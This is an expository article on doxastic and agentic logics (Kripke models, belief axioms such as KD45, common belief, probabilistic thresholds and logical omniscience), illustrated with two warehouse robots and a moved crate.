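# Doxastic and agentic logics: modelling what artificial agents believe, intend and do

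## What a logical model of an agent is

A logical model of an agent is a mathematical structure that represents the ways things might be and records which of them the agent considers possible or can bring about. It determines what formulas mean in doxastic and agentic logics. Doxastic logics, named after the Greek word for belief, are formal logics of belief. Agentic logics are formal logics of what agents do, can do and intend. Philosophers developed both in the twentieth century, mostly with people in mind. Computer scientists then adopted them for programs and robots because a formula for "robot b believes that the crate is in bay 1" has an exact meaning, and software can check what follows from it.

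### Belief as an operator on sentences

Propositional logic joins atomic sentences (p, q and so on) with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Doxastic logic adds an operator B_a for each agent a. For any sentence φ, B_a φ is also a sentence, read as "agent a believes that φ".

B_a is a modal operator. *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) defines a modal logic as one whose grammar has an intensional construct that takes sentences as inputs and produces sentences as outputs. "Intensional" means here that the truth value of φ does not settle the truth value of B_a φ, since an agent can believe a falsehood or fail to believe a truth. Because the output is a sentence, operators can be nested: B_a B_b p reads "a believes that b believes that p". Negation can go inside or outside the operator. B_b ¬p means that b believes p to be false, while ¬B_b p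 means only that b does not believe p, which is also the case when b has no view on p.

Logicians use possible worlds to define when B_a φ is true. Each world is a way things could be that settles whether each chosen atom is true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of a woman called Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. The atom p stands for "there is a hen in the yard" and q for "there is a dog in the yard". The four possible worlds are w1 with both animals, w2 with only the hen, w3 with only the dog, and w4 with neither. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. Suppose the yard holds a hen and no dog, so w2 is the actual world. Zoe hears clucking, which rules out w3 and w4, but she can't tell w1 from w2 by listening. The model has arrows from w2 to the worlds she still considers possible, w1 and w2 itself. There is a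 hen in both, so she believes p. There is a dog in w1 but not in w2, so she believes neither q nor ¬q.

A Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke, is this picture made general. It has three parts, M = (W, R, V):

- W is a non-empty set of worlds.
- R gives each agent a a relation R_a on W, the arrows. w R_a v means that at w, agent a considers v possible.
- V lists, for each atomic sentence, the worlds at which it is true.

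Write M, w ⊨ φ for "φ is true at world w of model M". An atom is true where V lists it, ¬φ is true where φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true where both parts are. The clause for belief is the one that does the work:

M, w ⊨ B_a φ if and only if M, v ⊨ φ for every world v such that w R_a v.

The encyclopedia uses Zoe to explain knowledge, which requires every world to have an arrow to itself, because correct information cannot rule out the actual world. Belief doesn't require this arrow, and an agent can believe something false only at a world without one. If a recording of a hen played day and night whatever the yard held, and Zoe took it for a real hen, the arrows from all four worlds would lead only to w1 and w2. If the yard were empty, w4 would be the actual world, and B_a p would be true there even though p is false.

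With two agents, a model may need several worlds in which the same facts hold. Suppose a and b both believe p, but b does not believe that a believes it. Take worlds w1 and w2, where p is true, and w3, where it is false. From w1, a's only arrow goes back to w1, while b's arrows go to w1 and w2. From w2, a's arrows go to w2 and w3. At w1 both agents believe p. But b considers w2 possible, and at w2 agent a is unsure of p, so B_b B_a p fails at w1. Worlds w1 and w2 differ only in what a believes, and merging them would destroy the example. No fixed finite number of worlds is enough to represent everything agents can believe about each other's beliefs.

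### True, satisfiable, valid

*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives standard definitions of truth in a model, satisfiability and validity. A formula is true in a model if it is true at every world of that model. It is satisfiable in a class of models if it is true at some world of some model in the class, and valid in the class if it is true at every world of every model in the class. A formula φ is therefore valid exactly when ¬φ is not satisfiable, so a search that covers every case and finds no counterexample to φ proves that φ is valid.

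In the model with the recording, B_a p is true at all four worlds and so true in the model. It is not valid, because in a model where Zoe hears nothing, her arrows lead to every world and B_a p is false. The sentence p ∧ B_a ¬p, which means that Zoe mistakenly believes the yard has no hen, is satisfiable, though not in this model. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues compare some easily confused formulas about knowledge, and their results also hold for belief. B_a p ∨ ¬B_a p is valid, because a sentence is either true at a world or not. B_a p ∨ B_a ¬p is not valid, because a may have no opinion about p. B_a (p ∨ ¬p) is valid, because p ∨ ¬p holds at every world the arrows could lead to. For the same reason, every agent in every Kripke model believes every logical truth, which is a strong assumption to make about a robot.

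Whether a formula is valid depends on the class of models. B_a φ → φ ("what a believes is true") fails in the model with the recording, but it is valid in the class of models where every world has an arrow to itself. Choosing rules for belief, usually KD45, therefore means choosing which models to admit.

A single model of a scenario can settle questions that the scenario's description leaves open. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues model two people, Alice and Bob, on their way to an interview, each of whom knows whether they themselves will be on time but not whether the other will. The model needs only four worlds, but in it Alice also knows that Bob knows whether he will be on time, both know that they both know this, and so on, although the description states none of this. A list of assumptions leaves such matters open, because what follows from the list is only what holds in all models of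 it. *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022) makes this point in arguing against defining a scenario by a single model. Its definition of a model of some assumptions requires only that they are all true together at some world. Requiring them to hold at every world would rule out "m is true and the agent does not know m", which is consistent but cannot hold throughout a model, since if m held everywhere the agent would know it.

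### Where these logics came from

Medieval philosophers discussed rules for knowledge, and Ralph Strode set out a general system of them in 1387. Modern work on the logic of knowledge starts with Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) interpreted both notions in terms of possible worlds, and Kripke models became the usual semantics for modal logics from the 1960s on. The logic of action also has medieval origins. Around 1100, Anselm of Canterbury analysed doing as making it so that something is, or is not, the case. By Belnap's account, the phrase "sees to it that" appears in Stig Kanger's work in 1957, in a formula about what someone ought to do, and Brian Chellas gave the first explicit semantics in 1969. *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* (Chellas 1992) restates it: an agent sees to it that φ if φ holds in every history "under the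 control of or responsive to the actions of" that agent. This clause has the same form as the one for belief but uses a different accessibility relation.

Belnap complained that nobody in this line of work had made clear what the arrows stood for. In 1988, he and Michael Perloff proposed stit (short for "sees to it that"), an operator based on an agent's choices among branching futures. Chellas conceded that his own operator was flawed because it made every agent see to whatever was necessarily true. Computer scientists meanwhile invented dynamic logic to reason about the steps of a program. According to *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018), stit identifies an action with its result, while dynamic logic also represents the means. The philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* treated intentions as commitments that shape later planning.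 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009), his analysis significantly influenced the logics of action that computer scientists built, including the BDI logics of belief, desire and intention.

### Two robots and a crate

Two robots, a and b, work in a warehouse. Both see a crate in bay 1. Let p mean "the crate is in bay 1". Robot b leaves, and while it is away, a moves the crate to bay 2. Robot b doesn't see or hear of the move, so it still believes p.

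The plot comes from the false-belief test in child psychology, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised in 1983. In the best-known version, from 1985, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and then Anne moves it to her own box. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind* (2023) lists the questions that go with the test: where the marble really is, where Sally will look for it, and, in harder versions, where Anne thinks Sally will look. The same questions can be asked about the crate.

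Logicians like the story because it is short but needs nearly every part of a logical model of an agent. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (2019) breaks it into four events (Sally puts the marble in the basket, she leaves, the marble is moved without her seeing, and she comes back) and uses only two atoms, one for whether Sally is in the room and one for whether the marble is in the basket. *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (2013) instead states a "principle of inertia", by which a belief persists over time unless there is belief to the contrary. A modeller therefore has to provide even for an agent continuing to believe what it believed before.

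### Three uses of the same formulas

The sentence "if b believes that the crate is in bay 1, and b has an order to fetch it, then b drives to bay 1" could be a requirement on a robot that nobody has built yet, a statement about a program that already runs, or a guess about a machine whose workings are obscure. The formula is the same in each case, but the conditions for its success differ.

A designer who specifies an agent writes the formulas first, and the program must then satisfy them. The formulas must be jointly satisfiable, or no program could meet them, and the behaviour the designer cares about must follow from them in every model. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues mention a railway crossing with a train, a gate and a controller, where the train must never be at the crossing while the gate is up. Such requirements are standards for a machine rather than findings about one, so "b never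 believes a contradiction" is a sensible requirement even if every robot on the market fails it.

To describe an existing program, the modeller starts with the code. Suppose b stores a map of the warehouse. The worlds are the possible states of the whole system, and b's arrows lead from each state to all the states in which the map b stores in the starting state would be correct. This defines B_b p in terms of b's memory, so the modeller does not have to settle whether robots really have beliefs. The model succeeds if it matches the program closely enough for results about the model to hold of the program. If the model leaves out the case where the map fails to load, a proof about the model does not cover that case.

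Mechanical checking of such models is well established for older multi-agent systems, but less so for agents built on large language models (programs trained on text, like those behind chatbots). *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally* (2026) reports no known earlier work that connects such checking to whether these agents follow a negotiation protocol. The paper uses a lighter method that checks individual messages while the agents run, which can catch a breach when it occurs but cannot prove that none will occur.

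Ascription is the hard case. Suppose a trained network steers b, and nobody can find a map in it. Robot b comes back and drives to bay 1, and an observer credits it with the belief that p. But a robot that always drives to bay 1 out of habit would have done the same. The ascription is useful only if it predicts what b does in situations that were not used to make it, and does so better than habit would. The obvious next test is to let b watch the move. *BeliefNest* (2025) varies the Sally-Anne task in a similar way for simulated embodied agents. In one condition Sally cannot see the transfer, in another she can, and in a third she sees it but the observer inferring her belief cannot confirm that she did.

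An agent's reports about itself are weaker evidence. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) translates a language model's written "internal beliefs" into logic, uses a solver to find contradictions, and lets the agent revise its text. This tests whether the text is consistent, but not whether the agent acts on it.

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) judged agents by their conduct instead. They gave language-model agents planning tasks in plain English, each with a formal model that the agents never saw, and checked every action against that model. By this test, an agent keeps track of constraints if every action it commits to is possible in the state where it takes it. An agent can fail the test even on a run that ends at the goal. The best configuration solved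 78% of the solvable tasks when it only had to write out a plan, and 40% when it had to act step by step. Acting should have been no harder, because an agent with enough moves could write the plan first and then carry it out, so the shortfall is due to the agents. The models tested include Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages will become outdated before the method does.

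The order of work is much the same whatever the model is for. The modeller starts with belief, because where b drives depends on where b thinks the crate is. This means choosing the rules that govern belief and deciding how many of the consequences of its beliefs b actually works out. Next comes how a's moving the crate changes each robot's beliefs, and then self-reference, because a robot that reasons about its own beliefs can run into problems that a robot reasoning about crates does not. Action and intention follow, covering what a did, what it could have done and what it was trying to do. Asking whether a deceived b, or was responsible for the wasted trip, requires combining all of these, so it comes after them. The modeller then uses a computer to check what the formulas imply and whether a program satisfies them. Comparing the model with a real system comes last, because the model must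 be finished before anyone can say which behaviour would count against it.

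## Choosing the rules that belief obeys

The crate story needs a model in which b believes something false while a is right about both the crate and b. Each rule a modeller adopts for belief restricts where the model's arrows may go. Five rules, which logicians call axioms, cover most of the choices. Their names are historical and mostly meaningless.

| Axiom | Formula | Condition on a's arrows |
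|---|---|---|
| K | B_a (φ → ψ) → (B_a φ → B_a ψ) | none |
| D | B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ | serial: at least one arrow leaves every world |
| T | B_a φ → φ | reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself |
| 4 | B_a φ → B_a B_a φ | transitive: if w R_a v and v R_a u, then w R_a u |
| 5 | ¬B_a φ → B_a ¬B_a φ | Euclidean: if w R_a v and w R_a u, then v R_a u |

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an axiom holds on a given pattern of arrows, whatever the facts at each world, if and only if the arrows meet the matching condition.

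Under axiom K, an agent that believes "if p then q" and believes p also believes q. For example, if b believes that the door is blocked whenever a crate is in bay 1, and believes that a crate is in bay 1, then b believes that the door is blocked. K holds in every Kripke model, however the arrows are arranged. It leads to logical omniscience, which means that the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. A modeller who finds this too demanding has to use another kind of model.

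D rules out believing both a sentence and its negation. If no arrow leaves a world, the agent considers no worlds possible there, so every formula is trivially true at all of them and the agent believes everything. D is worth dropping for an agent whose information can conflict, such as a robot that stores readings from two sensors without reconciling them. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) gives axioms for KD45 and for K45, the same logic without D, which it describes as merely introspective belief.

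Axiom T makes every belief true. It suits knowledge but not belief in general, though a modeller can keep it for selected sentences. In the system of van Ditmarsch and colleagues, each agent has some atoms of its own and is never mistaken about them. For example, robot b could be wrong about the crate but not about which gear it is in.

Under axiom 4, called positive introspection, an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. The axiom fails for a robot whose separate record of its own beliefs can be out of date. Such a robot may steer by a new map while its record still describes the old one.

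Under axiom 5, negative introspection, an agent that does not believe φ believes that it does not believe φ. This is easy to satisfy for a robot that can look up bay 1 on a finite map and find no entry. It is much harder for an agent that must work out all the consequences of its beliefs before it can be sure that φ is not among them. Dropping axiom 5 leaves the logic KD4.

### The crate in two worlds

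Let w1 be the actual world after the move, where the crate is in bay 2 and p ("the crate is in bay 1") is false. Let w2 be a world where p is true. Robot a's arrows go from w1 to w1 and from w2 to w2. Robot b's arrows go from w1 to w2 and from w2 to w2.

Both relations satisfy the conditions for KD45:

- They are serial, since each robot has exactly one arrow leaving each world.
- They are transitive. For b, the only two-step routes are w1 to w2 to w2, which the arrow from w1 to w2 already covers, and w2 to w2 to w2. For a, every route stays where it started.
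- They are Euclidean. Since only one arrow leaves each world, the condition reduces to requiring that the world at the end of each arrow has an arrow to itself. World w2 has one for b, and both worlds have one for a.

At w1, robot b's only arrow leads to w2, where p is true, so B_b p holds. This belief about the crate is mistaken, because p is false at w1. Robot a's only arrow from w1 leads back to w1, where B_b p holds, so B_a B_b p holds as well. At w2, a's arrow leads back to w2, where p is true, so B_a p holds there. Since b's arrow from w1 leads to w2, B_b B_a p holds at w1. This belief is also mistaken, because a believes ¬p at w1.

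In the model, robot a is also certain that b still believes p, which the story does not guarantee. If a suspects that b watched the move on a camera, the model needs a third world, w3, where p is false and b's arrow from w3 leads back to w3. Robot a then has arrows from each of w1 and w3 to both w1 and w3. At w1, a still believes ¬p but no longer believes that b believes p.

### How a wrong rule shows

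If the modeller adds T, robot b needs an arrow from w1 to itself, which makes B_b p false at w1. Robot b is now undecided rather than mistaken. *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance* (2024) has an operator W for false belief, and its logic of reflexive relations is the basic logic plus the single axiom ¬Wφ, which means that nobody falsely believes anything. The modeller can still write "b falsely believes p", but it is true in no model.

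A modeller can also introduce T unintentionally by adding symmetry to KD45. Someone who thinks of arrows as joining worlds that the agent cannot tell apart will naturally make them symmetric, so that each arrow has a partner running the other way. KD45 relations are already serial and transitive. Seriality gives an arrow from any world w to some world v, symmetry gives an arrow back from v to w, and transitivity then gives an arrow from w to itself. T therefore holds, and the agent can have only true beliefs.

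A subtler version of the mistake allows agents to have false beliefs but prevents them from thinking that other agents do. Bjorndahl and Sink (2026), in *A Semantics for Belief in Simplicial Complexes*, replace worlds with geometric figures whose corners represent the agents' perspectives. They prove that if belief is added by marking one set of figures as the ones that all agents take seriously, then B_a (B_b φ → φ) is valid, which means that a can never think b is mistaken. They avoid this by giving each agent its own set. In the two-world model, the formula is false for p at w1 because a knows that b is wrong.

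The test in each case is to write the story's conditions as a formula and check that some model in the chosen class satisfies it. Here the formula is ¬p ∧ B_b p ∧ B_a (¬p ∧ B_b p) ∧ B_b B_a p, and the two-world model shows that a KD45 model can satisfy it.

### Why belief gets KD45 and knowledge S5

If a relation is transitive and Euclidean, then whenever an arrow leads from w to v, the arrows from v go to exactly the same worlds as the arrows from w. If the relation is also serial, the arrows from each world lead to one non-empty cluster, in which every world has an arrow to itself and to every other world. The actual world can lie outside the cluster, as w1 does for b, and then some of the agent's beliefs may be false. S5, the usual logic of knowledge, consists of K, T and 5, from which D and 4 follow. In S5, the actual world is always inside the cluster.

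*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) uses S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, and both can suit machines. One can define a machine's knowledge as whatever is true in all states in which its memory is the same. "Has the same memory as" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so knowledge defined this way obeys S5. Whether belief obeys KD45 depends on which arrows the modeller draws. If machine b's arrows lead to every state in which its stored map is correct, axioms 4 and 5 can fail, because b may store a different map in some of those states. They hold if the arrows lead only to states in which the map is correct and b's memory is unchanged. D also holds, provided there is always such a state.

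For people, both introspection axioms are in dispute. Jaakko Hintikka accepted axiom 4 for knowledge and belief, arguing that someone who commits to knowing φ commits to it whatever they learn later. Wolfgang Lenzen objected to axiom 4 for belief, and Timothy Williamson objected to it for knowledge because observation is slightly inexact. Suppose a robot knows a crate's distance only to within one metre. If the crate is 5 metres away, the robot considers 4, 5 and 6 possible, so it knows that the distance is under 7. If the crate were 6 metres away, the robot would consider 7 possible and would not know that the distance is under 7. Since it considers 6 possible, it does not know that it knows the distance is under 7.

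A builder can avoid this problem by making the sensor reading part of each possible world. When the reading is 5, the robot considers distances from 4 to 6 possible whichever is the true one, so axiom 4 holds again. The philosophers' dispute is about whether people have anything like a reading they can consult without error, so someone modelling a program need not settle it.

Hintikka rejected axiom 5 for knowledge. A state with more information is possible from a state with less, but once the agent has learned more, its old state is no longer possible. The arrows are therefore not symmetric, whereas axioms T and 5 together would make them symmetric. Several logicians have since proposed systems between S4 (K, T and 4) and S5. One of these, S4.2, which Lenzen suggested, adds to S4 a condition called confluence: if arrows lead from one world to two others, then arrows from those two lead to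 some common world.

### Stalnaker's combined system

Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, gives another reason to reject 5 for knowledge: an agent with a false belief may be in no position to know that it lacks knowledge. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues consider the case where knowledge is S5, belief is KD45, knowledge implies belief, and the agent knows what it does and does not believe. They prove that the knowledge arrows are then the smallest reflexive, symmetric and transitive relation that includes the belief arrows. In the crate example, this relation links w1 and w2 in both directions for b, so b believes p while knowing that it does not know p. That may be acceptable if b holds p as a working assumption, but not if b is sure of p.

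Stalnaker's system treats belief as subjective certainty. Writing K_a φ for "a knows that φ", it takes S4 for knowledge and adds five axioms, to which Gamboa Guzman and Rozier (2024), in *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL*, give plain names:

- Knowledge implies belief: K_a φ → B_a φ.
- Consistency of belief: B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ.
- Positive introspection: B_a φ → K_a B_a φ.
- Negative introspection: ¬B_a φ → K_a ¬B_a φ.
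- Strong belief: B_a φ → B_a K_a φ.

These principles imply that B_a φ is equivalent to ¬K_a ¬K_a φ, so a believes φ exactly when, for all a knows, it knows φ. Suppose a believes φ. By strong belief, it believes that it knows φ. By consistency, it does not believe that it does not know φ, and so it does not know that it does not know φ. Conversely, suppose a does not believe φ. Then it knows that it does not believe φ and, since knowledge implies belief, it knows that it does not know φ.

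The crate model can include knowledge arrows for b from w1 to both w1 and w2, and from w2 to itself. Then b knows p at w2 but not at w1. At w1, b still considers w2 possible, so it believes p and believes that it knows p. It does not know that it lacks this knowledge, which is what Stalnaker wanted. The belief arrows are the same as before.

Klein, Roy and Gratzl prove in *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* that beliefs in this system obey exactly KD45 and that knowledge obeys S4.2. Gamboa Guzman and Rozier had a computer check the proof that the S4.2 axioms are complete. Knowledge here still requires more than true belief. For example, p could be true at worlds w1 and w3 and false at w2, with knowledge arrows from w1 to w2 and w3, from w2 to w3, and from each world to itself. At w1 the agent truly believes p because it would know p at w3, but it does not know p because w2 is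 still possible.

A modeller cannot add 5 for knowledge to Stalnaker's axioms without collapsing belief into knowledge. Suppose that an agent a believes φ but does not know it. By 5, a knows that it does not know φ, and so believes that it does not know φ. But by strong belief, a also believes that it knows φ, which contradicts consistency. So a knows everything it believes, and by T everything it believes is true. The axioms responsible are 5 for knowledge, D for belief, strong belief, and "knowledge implies belief". According to the Encyclopedia, dropping any one of them prevents the collapse. For a robot that acts on its best guess, strong belief is the natural one to drop.

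The reverse change, giving up 4 for knowledge, is less drastic, but its effect depends on how the modeller set up belief. Klein and colleagues show that with Stalnaker's five axioms the logic of belief stays KD45. If the modeller instead defines belief as ¬K_a ¬K_a φ and requires only T and confluence of knowledge, an agent can believe p and believe q without believing p ∧ q.

### Shared belief and common belief

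A group shares a belief if every member holds it. For two robots a and b, this is written B_a φ ∧ B_b φ. The belief is common, written Cφ, if everyone also believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. In a Kripke model, Cφ is true at a world w if φ is true at every world reachable from w in one or more steps, where each step can follow any member's arrow.

Fagin and colleagues explain the difference with traffic lights. Suppose every driver knows that red means stop, and obeys. A driver who does not know that the others know this still has reason to fear that someone will run a red light. In a model, a and b can both believe the rule without it being common belief. It is not common belief if following b's arrow and then a's leads to a world where the rule is not in force.

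In the crate example, by contrast, every arrow from w2 leads back to w2, so Cp is true there. At w1, b therefore believes that p is common belief, although a does not believe p.

Common belief does not obey all the rules that individual belief does. At w1, Cp is false, but C¬Cp is false too, because b's arrow leads to w2, where Cp is true. So axiom 5 fails for C even though it holds for both robots. Logicians knew this, and knew that D and 4 carry over. But in *Common Belief Revisited*, Ågotnes (2026) proves that C obeys two more principles, and that K, D, 4 and these two are a complete set. One is C(Cφ → φ): it is common belief that whatever is common belief is true. It comes from the Euclidean condition, which gives every world at the end of an arrow an arrow to itself. (Each agent has the same confidence in its own beliefs, B_a (B_a φ → φ), and Löb's theorem makes this a problem for an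 agent that reasons about its own proofs.)

The other principle depends on the number of agents. With two agents, if common belief leaves each of three sentences possible, then it also leaves open a situation in which common belief leaves two of them possible. Each sentence is true in a world at the end of some route through the arrows, and with only two agents, two of these three routes must begin with an arrow of the same agent. The Euclidean condition then makes the worlds at the ends of both routes reachable from the end of either first arrow. With three agents the principle fails, and a weaker one about four sentences replaces it. A modeller who reasons only about common belief therefore has to know how many agents there are.

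### Yes-or-no belief or degrees

A robot's software often stores probabilities, and someone has to decide when a probability counts as a belief. Under the Lockean thesis, named by the philosopher Richard Foley, an agent believes φ if its probability for φ is at least some threshold λ. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) point out that λ must be above 1/2, because otherwise the agent could believe both φ and ¬φ.

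Suppose a warehouse has 100 labelled bays. Robot b knows that exactly one label is wrong but not which, so it gives each label a probability of 0.99 of being right. If b believes anything with a probability of at least 0.95, it believes of each label that it is right. The probability that five given labels are all right is 0.95, so b believes that too. For six labels the probability is 0.94, so b does not believe that all six are right. For all 100 it is 0, because one label is wrong. Each of b's beliefs could be true, but they cannot all be true together.

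This is Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, with bays in place of tickets. A Kripke model cannot represent b's beliefs because, under K, b would also believe their conjunction, and therefore a contradiction. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* adds two more difficulties for thresholds. One is the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. The other is that purely statistical evidence can make something very probable without seeming to justify believing it.

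One reply is to give up closure under conjunction, so that believing φ and believing ψ no longer guarantees believing φ ∧ ψ. Robot b can then trust any one label for a single trip, but it cannot plan a tour of all 100 bays assuming that every label is right. A designer can compensate by raising the probability threshold for belief. If b needs up to 100 beliefs at once and each has a probability of at least 0.9995, their conjunction has a probability of at least 0.95, because the chances of error add up to at most 0.05.

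Threshold beliefs are closed under some probabilities. Flaminio and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when there is a strongest believed sentence and each single possibility that makes it true is more probable than all the possibilities that make it false combined. With n equally likely possibilities, this requires a threshold above (n − 1)/n. For the 100 bays, the threshold must be above 0.99, and b then no longer believes any label.

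Hannes Leitgeb's stability rule keeps closure by setting a stricter condition for belief. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, defines a proposition as stable if its probability stays above the threshold after the agent learns anything compatible with it. The agent believes whatever follows from the strongest stable proposition. In the warehouse, the only stable proposition is the trivial one that some label is wrong. For any narrower set of suspect bays, b could learn that the wrong label is on one of two bays, one inside the set and one outside, and the probability that it is in the set would fall to 1/2. So b again believes nothing about any particular label.

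The rule allows more beliefs when the probabilities are uneven. Suppose a forklift hit the sign at bay 17, and b gives probability 0.96 to that label being the wrong one, with the other 99 bays sharing the remaining 0.04. "Bay 17 has the wrong label" is now stable at 0.95, and b believes that the other 99 labels are all right. But the result depends on what else is in the model, even if it has nothing to do with the labels. Adding a fair coin that has landed out of b's sight splits each possibility in half. If b then learned that either bay 17 is mislabelled and the coin landed heads, or some other bay is mislabelled, its probability for bay 17 would be 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92. The proposition is therefore no longer stable, and b loses the belief.

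Revising stable beliefs directly does give the same result as updating the probabilities and applying the rule again. But Mierzewski shows that reasoning by cases largely fails with this approach. An agent might believe φ if it learned E, and also if it learned F, but not if it learned only that E or F is true.

A third reply is to add degrees of belief to the logic itself. Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) give each agent a belief base, a list of the sentences it explicitly holds, with a whole-number weight for each. A group believes φ to degree k if φ still follows after removing any set of sentences whose weights total at most k. In their example, a committee of four agrees that a project deserves funding if and only if its idea is innovative and its team is strong. Ann believes the idea is innovative, and Cath believes it is not. Bob believes the team is strong, and John believes it is not.

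Suppose each member gives the funding rule weight 3, and Ann's opinion has weight 4, Bob's 2, Cath's 1 and John's 3. When Ann and Bob pool their lists, they believe in funding the project to degree 1, since removing Bob's opinion, with weight 2, would undo the conclusion. Cath and John believe the opposite to degree 3, because undoing their conclusion means removing both of their opinions, with total weight 4. The disagreement among all four has strength 3, the least weight they would have to remove to make their pooled list consistent (Bob's 2 and Cath's 1).

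The same method works for the bays. Suppose b's list contains "this label is right" for each label, with weight 1, and "exactly one label is wrong", with weight 1,000. The list is inconsistent, but only to strength 1. To degree 1, b believes that exactly one label is wrong but has no view on any particular label, because removing the sentence about that label would leave a list implying that the label is wrong. Deciding whether a formula of this logic is valid is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows polynomially with the formula's length, though the time may grow exponentially. Ordinary KD45 with two or more agents is in the same class, so the degrees add little to the worst-case complexity. The weights are not probabilities, so a designer whose robot stores probabilities still has to decide how to convert them.

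## Modelling agents that do not draw every consequence

Logical omniscience comes from axiom K together with a rule called necessitation, by which B_a φ is a theorem whenever φ is. Both hold in every Kripke model, so redrawing the arrows does not help. Suppose that ψ follows from φ:

1. φ → ψ is a theorem.
2. B_a (φ → ψ) is a theorem, by necessitation.
3. B_a φ → B_a ψ is a theorem, by K and line 2.

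If ψ follows only from φ and χ together, then φ → (χ → ψ) is a theorem, and using K twice gives B_a φ → (B_a χ → B_a ψ). The same works for any number of premises, so a believes everything that follows from its beliefs taken together.

No physical agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, points out the absurd result that anyone who knew the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers, would know all their theorems. One obstacle is time. A robot that uses a truth table to check whether a sentence with 60 atoms follows from its map must check 2^60 rows, which takes 36 years at a billion rows a second. Cleverer methods are usually much faster, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in all cases what follows from what once the language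 includes "every" and "some". The other obstacle is memory, because p alone implies ¬¬p, ¬¬¬¬p, and so on, and a finite memory cannot store them all.

Omniscience combines several principles, and an agent may satisfy some without the others. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) lists closure under implication, logical equivalence, conjunction and disjunction. For example, an agent that believes every sentence whose probability meets a threshold may believe two sentences but not their conjunction. It still believes everything that follows from any single belief, because a consequence is at least as probable as the sentence it follows from.

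### What the idealisation is for

In "The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I" (1991), Stalnaker asked what purpose it serves to assume that agents believe every consequence of their beliefs. The assumption might be like ignoring friction in physics, which is harmless when friction is small. That would justify it for an agent whose inferences are easy enough to finish before it has to act. It would not justify it for a robot looking for the shortest tour of 100 bays, because the robot's task is to work out an answer that its map already determines.

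The model might instead be a standard of rationality that real agents fall short of. But no designer could build a robot that meets this standard, and a robot that drained its battery deriving tautologies while trying to meet it would perform worse.

The most common defence is to reinterpret the operator. Hintikka mentioned in 1962 that it could stand for what follows from an agent's knowledge, though he did not favour this reading. Hector Levesque took it up in 1984. *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases* (Lorini and Romero, 2019) quotes a definition in which an agent explicitly believes a sentence when it actively holds the sentence to be true, and implicitly believes it when it "follows from what is believed". On this reading, B_a φ describes the information agent a holds, whether or not a has concluded φ.

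For some purposes, it is useful to model an agent as omniscient, meaning that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If a robot's log leaks, its owner needs to know everything an intruder could work out from it, so it is safer to assume the intruder will draw every consequence. This assumption is less suitable for predicting behaviour, because an agent acts on the conclusions it has reached. Lorini and Romero give the example of a robot working with a person. The standard model represents what the robot thinks she could infer, given enough time, but not what it thinks she actually believes.

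The defence has critics even as an account of rationality. *Logical Omnipotence and Two notions of Implicit Belief* argues that it faces serious normative problems, and develops two narrower notions, accessible belief and stable belief. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds a related fault in standard Bayesianism, which assumes that an agent can access all its information instantly. He would like a model that drops this assumption without assuming that the agent stores information in a particular form, such as sentences, but he thinks it is not obvious that one exists. Someone modelling a program has an easier job, because the code shows how the program stores information. Most of the repairs below assume stored sentences, which is much more reasonable for a robot with a database than for a trained network.

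### Awareness and impossible worlds

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) keep the Kripke model but have the modeller list, for each agent and each world, the sentences the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly believes φ if B_a φ is true and φ is on the list. Let p again mean "the crate is in bay 1", and let q mean "the door beside bay 1 is blocked". If b's list contains p and p → q but not q, then b can explicitly believe p and p → q without explicitly believing q.

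The modeller has to fill in the list, because the logic allows any list. It's also unclear what awareness is. Fagin and Halpern suggested several readings, one of which is that the agent can compute whether the sentence is true within some limit of time or space. If awareness only means having the concepts, the list contains every sentence built from familiar atoms. Logicians call this propositional awareness. It can model a robot that has never heard of fire doors, but not one that is slow at reasoning, because a robot that is aware of p and q in this sense, and believes p and p → q, also explicitly believes q.

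*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) lets an agent implicitly know a sentence and be aware of it without explicitly knowing it. Explicit knowledge still obeys axiom 4 (positive introspection), though not axiom 5 (negative introspection), and the paper acknowledges that it barely addresses the objection that introspection is too much to ask of people.

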